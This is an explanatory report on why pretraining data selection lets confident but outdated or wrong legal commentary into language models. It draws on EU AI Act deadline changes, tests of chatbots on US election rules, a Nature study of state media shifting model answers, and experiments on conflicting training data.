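# Curating pretraining data when fluent sources misstate law and policy

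## What is a governance fact, and how is training text chosen?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents, most of them from the web. Developers can't read them all, so they use automatic rules to choose which ones to include, a process called data selection or data curation. These rules work well against spam and broken pages, but they are less reliable against a confident, well-written article that misstates the law, because it looks similar to an accurate one.

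Many fluent articles misstate law and policy. Official text is the record itself, such as a statute, regulation, judgment, gazette or parliamentary vote. Commentary is what others write about that record, such as a news story, law-firm memo, blog or forum post. Most people learn about the law from commentary, and language models probably do too. Developers who want to limit the damage can score documents for quality and remove those with low scores, tell the model where each document came from, or give documents from trusted sources more weight. Any of these methods might reduce factual error, or might mainly replace one bias with another. Developers can't tell which has happened until they define what counts as an error.

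### Five ways to misstate a law

A governance fact is a statement about what a law, rule or public body says, does or requires that anyone can check against an official record for a given place and date. Such a statement can be wrong about the rule's content (what it demands, and of whom), its legal status (proposed, passed, in force, struck down), the jurisdiction, the date, or the body responsible, and it can be wrong about one of these while being right about the other four. For example, the sentence "In July 2026 the European Commission changed the EU's AI law to give makers of high-risk systems more time" names the wrong body but is right about the place, the month, the substance and the fact that the change became law. The Commission could only propose the change, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, then adopted.

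The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties, short of an outright ban, on "high-risk" systems. Some are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, which EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate. When do the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply?

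EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the Act's publication in the Official Journal to 12 July 2024. Article 113 of that text, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, set a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and a starting date of 2 August 2027 for the product group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, rewrote Article 113 and moved both dates. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

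| High-risk systems | Date set in 2024 | Date since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses (e.g. recruitment, credit scoring) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products (e.g. medical devices, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This is the only amendment so far to move these dates. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same current dates. The phrase "in force" can still mislead. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but in EU usage a law can be in force for years before a particular duty in it applies.

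### Three fluent wrong answers

> The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026, so companies that use AI in hiring should already comply.

This is a stale statement, meaning that it was true when written but the law has since changed. It is also a fair paraphrase of official text, because the Journal issue of July 2024 still carries the old date and always will. Copies of the old article are easy to find. activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, DATUREX's *Art. 113 AI Act* and Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* all reproduce the 2024 wording. DATUREX records that it retrieved the text on 18 June 2026, so an attentive reader can tell that the copy predates the amendment.

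> On 19 November 2025 the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk deadlines.

On that day the European Commission published only a draft, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and the deadlines did not change for another eight months. Itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* contains a milder version of the same mistake. Its headline describes the obligations as "delayed to December 2027" based on a political agreement of 7 May 2026, though its opening sentence describes the agreement correctly. A week later, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still referred to a draft. The headline was therefore wrong in May and became right in July. This is the reverse of a stale statement, which starts out right and becomes wrong, and it is just as hard to detect from the wording.

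> Under the AI Pact, providers of high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements during the transitional period.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, describes the AI Pact as a voluntary initiative. The Act's own preamble, in a recital that Springlex prints under the heading "Voluntary compliance during transitional period", encourages providers to start early but does not require it, so the sentence is wrong to present this as a duty. Other errors are subtler. The 2026 amendment obliges the Commission to publish, by 2 September 2027, guidance on how providers should plan the monitoring of their systems after sale, including a voluntary template. A summary that reads "providers must adopt the Commission's monitoring template by 2 September 2027" names the right subject, institution and date, but it is false because providers must have a plan and can choose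 whether to use the template.

A California bill is a starker example of mistaken status. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's text is still public and is worded like a statute, using "shall" to state duties. The veto is in a separate record, so someone who reads only the bill cannot learn that it never became law. A sentence such as "SB 1047 requires developers to test their models" can therefore summarize an official document accurately but misstate the law.

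### What falls outside the definition

Many disputes about the AI Act are about how to interpret it. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The existence of this exemption is a governance fact, but whether a particular software update counts as a significant change is a matter of legal interpretation, and competent lawyers can disagree about it until a regulator or a court decides. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the EU's legislators concede that the original definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for providers to determine whether their systems qualified.

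Policy opinion is easier to separate out. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and no official record could prove that judgement right or wrong. A curator who removed the article as inaccurate would be excluding a viewpoint.

The number of practices that the Act bans is a borderline case. The Commission's guide lists nine, while *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, gives ten. Both start from the same eight original bans. The 2026 amendment added two lettered points to Article 5, (ba) and (bb). The Commission treats sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material as a single item, whereas the independent site counts two new prohibitions. Anyone can check that the amendment added two points, but the total depends on how they are counted. Questions like this do not belong in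 a measure of factual error unless they say how to count, because marking "nine" or "ten" as false would only penalize a different counting convention.

### Why commentary piles up, and its errors with it

The EU publishes a regulation once, in 24 languages, but anyone can write about it as often as they like, and many people have a commercial reason to. Beneath its copy of Article 113, activeMind.legal offers the services of its legal experts. When Lewis Silkin announced that the amendment had entered into force, it referred readers to its earlier articles about the negotiations. A single change of date can therefore lead one firm to publish several articles, and many other firms, newspapers, software vendors and bloggers write about regulations too. It would be surprising if commentary didn't outnumber the official text for any law that businesses care about, though this is inferred from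 incentives rather than a count.

Copying follows from the same incentives, since repeating a statement takes less work than checking it. Some copying is literal. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a memo on the Commission's proposal, appears at three addresses on the firm's site. More often, a writer paraphrases another writer. Either way, a correction to the original does not reach the copies. Copying therefore tends to produce coherent error, a false statement that appears in the same form wherever it occurs. Independent mistakes produce scattered error, such as different wrong dates in different documents.

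Careful institutions also make independent errors. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, but according to the Official Journal, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The timeline is commentary in the sense used here, even though it is on an official website. Raposo's opinion piece, a polemical blog post, correctly places Parliament's vote in June and is the better source on this one point.

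Accuracy also varies within a single document. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, correctly gives 2 December 2027 as the compliance date for most Annex III systems. The next line presents the Act's transparency rules as due to "still activate on August 2, 2026", but the article appeared on 29 November 2026, nearly four months after that date. A filter that keeps or drops whole documents cannot separate the two lines.

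### One memo's route into a model

Suppose that in March 2025 a law firm posts an English memo with the sentence "High-risk obligations apply from 2 August 2026." The sentence is correct when posted, at least for Annex III. A typical route from the firm's website into a language model has seven steps.

Most open pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages collected since 2008, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. If the firm corrects its memo in August 2026, the copy saved earlier does not change. Whole collections go out of date in the same way. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a pool of Common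 Crawl text from before 2023 that contains 240 trillion tokens, the units in which a model processes text, usually words or fragments of words. The AI Act became law in 2024, so a model trained on that pool alone could learn about it only as the proposal that the Commission published in 2021.

Next, an extraction program tries to keep only the readable text of each web page, which is mostly code, menus and hidden labels. The hidden labels often include the publication date. If the memo's date appears only there, or in a line near the title that the program misclassifies as part of a menu, the program keeps the sentence about 2 August 2026 but removes the only indication of when it was true.

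Simple filters then check language and repetition. A language filter estimates how likely a document is to be in English and drops it if the estimate is below a threshold. It keeps the memo but drops 23 of the 24 official versions of the Act, which are in other languages. A repetition filter measures how many lines, paragraphs or short word sequences in a document are duplicates, because repetitive pages are thought to carry little information. This filter may be more likely to remove official text. The 2026 amendment inserts almost the same sentence into seven articles of a civil aviation law and repeatedly uses the phrase "is replaced by the following". Whether a filter would remove the amendment depends on the threshold, but a lively memo is less likely to be removed. Another common rule requires at least two occurrences of ordinary English words such as "the" and "with", which any memo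 satisfies.

Mohri and colleagues measured how much these steps remove, using a random sample of about 670 million tokens.

| Filter applied to the raw sample | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition only | 45.3% |
| Common English words only | 50.4% |
| All of these plus similar rules | 13% |
| The same, then deduplication and quality scoring | 2.1% |

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, so it might reduce the three copies of the CMS memo to one. But it compares only wording, so it would keep fifty memos that each give the same outdated deadline in different words. Similar wording also gives no reason to prefer the official copy of a passage to a reproduction.

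The next step is quality scoring, in which a small model called a quality classifier scores each document, roughly by how closely it resembles text its makers consider good, so that they can drop the low scorers. Albalak and colleagues describe all such methods as combining a utility function, which assigns each document a number, with a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide what to do with the document. For instance, one might estimate the probability that a document is a Wikipedia article and keep it only if that probability is above 0.9. This calculation doesn't check the document against the Official Journal, so a clear, well-organised memo should score well even if its deadline is out of date.

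The developers then mix the remaining documents. Filtering sets the number of times a document appears in the training data to zero or one, while mixing allows any whole number. Albalak and colleagues note that developers very commonly set these counts for whole categories, with one value for all web text and another for all books. A regulation and a blog post about it, both taken from the web, then receive the same count. Source reliability weighting, which gives more weight to documents from sources judged accurate, would need finer categories.

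Nobody compares the memo's date with the law at any of these steps. Albalak and colleagues identify five common aims of data selection: better model performance, more efficient use of data, efficient selection, clean evaluation, and less bias and toxicity. Factual accuracy is not among them, although it can affect selection indirectly through performance. Developers often choose a filter by training trial models on its output and testing them. A filter that favoured outdated memos would score worse if the tests included questions about the AI Act, but they seldom include such questions. Mohri and colleagues compared datasets by how well models predicted general, educational and synthetic text, and on benchmarks such as ARC-Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). They note that non-factual text which looks identical to high-quality text could be harmful, and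 that they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. Their measurements were not about law, so this is weak evidence of how much misleading legal commentary Common Crawl contains.

The last step is training itself. A model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters; those in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues had between 15 million and 7 billion. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which for each token is

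loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have an average loss of about 10.8. The best model that Mohri and colleagues trained on their small unfiltered sample reached 3.37. Suppose a model is given the memo up to "High-risk obligations apply from 2" and assigns "August" a probability of 10%. The next word is "August", so the loss on that token is 2.3. After training on enough similar documents, the probability might rise to 90% and the loss fall to 0.1. Training on memos that said "December" instead would raise the probability of "December" in the same way, because the loss formula doesn't account for which date is legally correct.

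## What do models get wrong about law and government, and is training text the cause?

Training can teach a model an outdated deadline as readily as a current one, so we would expect finished chatbots to make this kind of mistake. Much of the recent evidence on whether they do comes from the months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when several organisations tested chatbots on voting rules. These rules suit this kind of test because each state writes its own, legislatures and courts change them often, and officials publish answers to most questions a voter might have. The mistakes are harder to explain than to count because chatbots now often search the web before they answer, so a wrong deadline may come from a page the chatbot just found rather than from pretraining.

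### Error rates on election law

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on the election law of ten states, with web search on. The researchers asked 15 ordinary voter questions per state. Seven, on matters such as postal voting and identification, were the same for every state, and eight covered the state's own procedures. The researchers wrote reference answers from official sources, and seven analysts compared the models' answers with them.

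Of the 900 answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline. About 6% were outdated and another 6% were otherwise inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. The overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the answers left more out.

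Many of the outdated answers were about particular laws. Arizona used to give voters five business days after an election with a federal race to confirm a signature that officials could not verify. A temporary law for 2024 to 2026 makes it five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. Minnesota has let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot since 2024, yet the models' answers often still required a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. A court had ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not reject a postal ballot just because the date on its envelope was wrong or missing, but all six models, in at least one of the two languages, answered that it could.

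The wording of a question also mattered. Utah asks postal voters for four digits of identification, but officials can still count a ballot without them if they verify the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a ballot could still count without them. A test with only direct questions would probably miss some of the errors that ordinary users encounter.

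These rates describe hard cases, since the researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed recently or were before the courts. They also asked each model each question only once per language.

A larger test covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner founded, and NPR reported on it on 2 November (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample on voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could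 have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting rules were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that the web version gave comparable results, according to McQue.

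In a narrower test for The Washington Post, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Of these, 48% failed to name the address's congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. ChatGPT also listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which has none this year.

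A fourth test, by the company Forum AI, produced the highest error rate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error.

An older test gives a rough idea of how models did without search. Before three German state elections in 2024, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch questioned models through developer interfaces, which then normally answered without searching the web. It found that outdated information was a consistent problem.

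| Test | What it measured | Result | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, six models | 6% outdated, 6% otherwise inaccurate, 16% incomplete | On |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting logistics, seven products | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | Yes: about ten citations per answer across the whole test |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Congressional district of an address, six chatbots | 22% wrong where the guide named a district | Yes: chatbots cited websites |
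| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, May 2026 | Election questions, four chatbots | Nearly 36% with a factual error | Probably: testers also graded the choice of sources |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2024 | German state elections, three models | GPT-4o about 14%, GPT-3.5 about 30%, Gemini 45–60% inaccurate | Probably off |

Ranking the tests by these numbers would be a mistake because one test counts an answer as wrong if any statement in it is false, another checks a single fact, and the questions differ in difficulty. A figure from 2025 is also hard to compare with the others and is less closely related to law. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a monitor run by the company NewsGuard, which found that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods in 35% of their answers about the news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

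Findings about election questions also may not carry over to other areas of law, such as AI regulation or agency powers. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that officials, civic groups and journalists put more work into explaining elections than into most other public business. A model might well do worse on the EU AI Act's deadlines than on Arizona's election deadlines, but this is a conjecture based on how much good text is available.

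### Four causes of a wrong answer

Identical wrong answers can have different causes, and better pretraining data would fix only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood learned from text | Blog posts treat California's vetoed SB 1047 as law, and the model repeats the claim | The model repeats the error with search off, and the training text contains it |
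| A stale statement | A model gives Minnesota's old rule on ballot witnesses | The answer matches an earlier version of the law |
| A guess where the model learned nothing | A chatbot assigns a house to the wrong congressional district | The answer changes from one try to the next |
| A bad retrieved page | A chatbot copies a wrong district from a website | The cited page contains the error, and the error disappears with search off |

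The Post found a clear case in which the source page was wrong. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated and had put the county in the wrong district. The site's owner, who described himself to Schaul and Duncan as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page. A chatbot that opens it now should get the corrected version, but a later model trained on a crawler's saved copy could still learn the old error.

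Good sources can make models more accurate. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models' accuracy in judging political claims more than tripled on average when researchers gave them summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. But chatbots don't reliably direct people to the best sources. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

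Outdated statements are harder to trace, because they can come from either training text or search. Official sites may be out of date, and de la Fuente and colleagues urge election offices to remove old pages and PDFs from past elections. In their tests, no model got more than 70% of answers fully right in Arizona, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart, while scores in Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%. The researchers infer that Arizona lacks up-to-date information that is easy to find, whereas Ohio's results reflect differences in the models' abilities. That is plausible, but the models would also make the same mistakes about Arizona if they had all learned from the same outdated commentary.

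Some of their other results suggest more strongly that errors came from the models' memory. DeepSeek referred to 2024 election dates 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers, as one might expect if its training text ended around then. Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the models probably skipped the web search in these cases. If so, the models did much worse from memory than with search, although the questions they answered without searching may differ from the rest.

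Language models guess because they can always produce a fluent next word, even on a point that their training text never covered. Few documents state which district a particular house is in, so a chatbot that doesn't look up the address has little information to base an answer on. The AI Democracy Projects (2024), a research collaboration that tested five models in January 2024, described many of the errors it found as "plausible-sounding unverified guesses". All five models missed Texas's ban on wearing campaign clothing at the polls. Different models can therefore make the same guess, perhaps because each gives the rule that is usual elsewhere. In that case, asking the question again would not reveal that the answer was a guess.

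Models can also learn outdated statements from text, but these need a different remedy from statements that were never true. Attaching dates to documents might help with old deadlines, but it can't correct a blog post that was wrong when it was published.

To find out how much pretraining contributes to these errors, testers would need to ask the same model the same questions several times with search on and several times with it off. The 2026 tests were designed to measure what voters see, so they provide little evidence about pretraining's contribution.

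### How to trace an error to training text

Suppose a model without web access keeps answering that the AI Act's high-risk obligations apply from 2 August 2026. Researchers can try to connect the answer to particular documents by searching the training data, estimating each document's influence, or retraining the model.

A corpus search looks for the statement in the training data. If it turns up in 3,000 memos, the model could have learned it there, but the search can't prove that it did, since the data may also contain the correct date. The search will also miss memos that express the old date in other words. The larger obstacle is that leading developers do not publish their training data. Outsiders can partly get round this with a memorisation test, giving the model the first half of a distinctive passage to see whether it produces the second half. If it does, that is good evidence that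 the passage, or a close copy, was in the training data. A failed test is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models can reproduce only a small part of what they were trained on.

Influence estimates use the mathematics of training to rank documents by their effect on an answer. For any text, one can compute a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on that text would change if that parameter rose slightly. In the simplest form of training, one step on a document changes the parameters by −η × g(document), where g(document) is the document's gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on the wrong answer then changes as follows:

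change in loss on the answer ≈ −η × [g(answer) · g(document)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, the step lowers the loss on "2 August 2026", making that answer more probable. A negative total means the document makes that answer less probable, as a memo with the correct date might.

The formula describes one small training step, but pretraining takes a great many, and a document's effect depends on what the model has already learned. A document can also score highly because it shares a topic or some wording with the answer. If a hundred memos repeat the same deadline, each may receive a little of the credit, and removing the top-ranked one might change nothing. Influence estimates are most useful for choosing which documents to investigate further.

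Researchers can test cause directly by training two models in the same way, except that one never sees the suspect documents, and comparing their answers. Because answers can also differ by chance between training runs, a careful experiment repeats each version several times. That costs far too much for a large commercial model, and only its developer has the data. A cheaper approach is to continue pretraining a finished open model on added documents. This can prove that the documents can produce an error, but not that they produced the same error in another model, where they were mixed with trillions of other tokens. Small models trained from scratch allow tighter control, especially when studying the effects of conflicting documents.

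### Following state media into a model

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined corpus search, memorisation tests and additional pretraining with tests of commercial chatbots. They studied "state-coordinated media", their term for news that a government scripts or selects. Their Chinese material consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

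In Study 1, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open training dataset filtered from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two assistants checked pairs just above the threshold, and one judged that 86% involved copying, the other 95%. The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that named political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

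The paper reports about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This overstates the contrast a little, because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state media, the ratio was about 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news domains, so blocking all of those domains would have left about 88% of the matches in the dataset. The researchers' list of domains was probably incomplete, however. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matches were partial, and some pages shared only stock official phrases with the articles, so a match does not always mean that the page reprinted an article.

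OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so in Study 2 the researchers looked for memorised text in the models' output. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and compared the continuations with the originals. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn one ending into the other was less than 40% of the length of the longer ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

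The models' completions are good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but they don't measure how much state media it contained, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. One phrase that a model completed exactly was a call to enhance the "Four Consciousnesses" and strengthen the "Four Confidences". A model can memorise a slogan like that without learning anything false about an institution.

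**Study 3: added pretraining.** The third study is the one that tests cause. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles scripted by the Chinese government;
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic and date;
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that matched state-coordinated media.

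They then trained every version to follow instructions, using the same English examples, and asked 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a Llama model trained without the extra Chinese text. If a set of documents had no effect, about 50% of answers would be judged more favourable.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. Scripted news raised the rate most, but all three collections raised it, so part of the effect may come from Chinese-language text in general. The change could be large. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country. The version trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

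The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially those that share tokens with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. The paper's further checks include a repeat with Llama 3.1.

Outsiders can't add documents to ChatGPT's training data, so Study 4 tested a prediction about its answers. If a model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state-coordinated media should make those answers more favourable to China's government than the English ones. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance.

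With a language model as judge, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The larger model in each family showed the stronger effect. Prompts in Chinese also made several models more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

Real users may not ask the questions researchers ask, so the fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

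In the sixth and last study, the researchers tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government has unusual influence over text in that language. They put 4,941 questions to two GPT and two Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was the one that favoured those in power. The result was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because the Claude models tend to avoid judging political figures.

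### How far the evidence goes

Waight and colleagues state that no single one of their studies is decisive. The comparison between countries is a correlation, and differences between languages could have other causes. They argue that influence through training data explains all six results better than any rival explanation does. Study 3 provides most of the causal evidence, but they caution that the model was trained on the state media after the rest of its pretraining text, and text used late in training probably has more influence than text used early. They do not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

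An anonymous reviewer for *Nature* made the same objection: commercial models are trained on government text mixed with neutral and critical material, whereas the experiment used almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers agreed that the study was only suggestive, but replied that the corpus search had shown state-coordinated text to be a fairly large fraction of the data on sensitive subjects, and that the model's instruction training came after the state media.

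The paper's models are also old. The researchers reran tests with current models, including a comparison across 38 countries with GPT-5.5, and report in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, that the findings held. They have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models.

The main limitation of the studies as evidence about factual error is that they do not check whether answers are true. They measure where state-coordinated text appears and how favourable the answers are. No official record settles a question like "Is China an autocracy?" A test of governance facts would ask, for example, whether China's constitution limits a president to two terms, which it has not done since 2018. How favourably a model describes the National People's Congress does not determine whether it gets the congress's powers right. The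 studies are strong evidence that repeated text from an interested source can shift a model's answers, but only indirect evidence that such text makes a model misstate the law.

One small study in the paper's supplement compares answers with official recommendations. The researchers collected 1,128 recommended ages for childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at how many months a child should receive each dose. Every model's most common answer was the American age. Even where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 50.8% (Opus) to 68.8% (GPT-4) of the time.

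In those cases, a model was more likely to give the country's own recommendation if few people elsewhere spoke the language. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would match the official age about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of the world's speakers of its language, and almost 17% of the time for one with 98%. This fits the idea that a health ministry has more influence over a model when there is less competing text in the ministry's language, but the researchers did not test that by changing the training data.

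The test measures which country's rule a model supplies when the user doesn't name a jurisdiction, and these three models usually supplied the American one. The figures are not simple error rates either, because the question has no single correct answer unless it names a country. A German speaker who receives the American age may be badly served, but the model has not necessarily misstated Germany's recommendation.

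## Which version does a model learn when documents disagree?

Some memos in a training dataset may give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties, while others give 2 December 2027. The loss formula doesn't itself favour either date, so what the model learns depends on how often each appears, whether the wrong documents agree with one another and, less strongly, how the documents are written. Researchers have studied these influences mainly with arithmetic, invented biographies and familiar facts such as capital cities, so most conclusions about law are inferences. In this research, a model "prefers" a statement if it gives that statement a higher probability than a rival one.

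### How often each version appears

Suppose 100 documents contain the words "High-risk obligations apply from 2", and that 70 continue with "August" and 30 with "December". Suppose also that nothing earlier in the documents helps the model tell the two groups apart. If it gives "August" a probability of p and "December" the rest, then

average loss = −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p).

The result is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.76 when p is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards reproducing the proportions in its data, whichever date is correct.

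A model trained on conflicting text may give several answers at random or only the most frequent one, according to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025). The answer users see depends partly on how the chatbot picks words. If 70% of the conflicting text says "August", a chatbot that picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities would say "August" about 70% of the time. One that always picks the most probable word would say it every time.

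Frequency matters in real pretraining too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, across languages and from early in training. The relationship is loose for individual facts. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. These results are about recall of a fact, not which of two conflicting versions a model learns.

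Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which version a model learns by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems with worked solutions. Some solutions were correct, and the rest followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac. Krestnikov varied the mix of correct and false solutions, then showed each model a correct and a false solution to the same problem and recorded which it preferred.

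| Correct / false solutions in training | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

These figures come from the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters. A model that reproduced the proportions perfectly would prefer the false solution in every pair once false solutions were in the majority, so the rise is presumably gradual because such a small model learns imperfectly. A modest majority of false text was enough to make the model prefer the false solution in a large majority of pairs.

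For a governance fact, a version's share of the documents that address the same point probably matters more than its share of the whole corpus. A million pages about football don't contradict a memo about Article 113. The two shares can differ widely, as they did for state-coordinated text in Waight and colleagues' corpus search.

### Whether the errors agree with each other

Suppose half the documents on a point give the correct date and the other half are split evenly among five wrong dates. A model that reproduces these proportions gives the correct date a probability of 0.5 and each wrong date 0.1. A test that compares the correct date with one wrong date at a time would give this model a perfect score, even though the model favors the correct date only because it is the most common one in the data.

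Studies of contradictory training data have generally used this kind of pairwise test. To avoid the problem, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the possible errors:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …]

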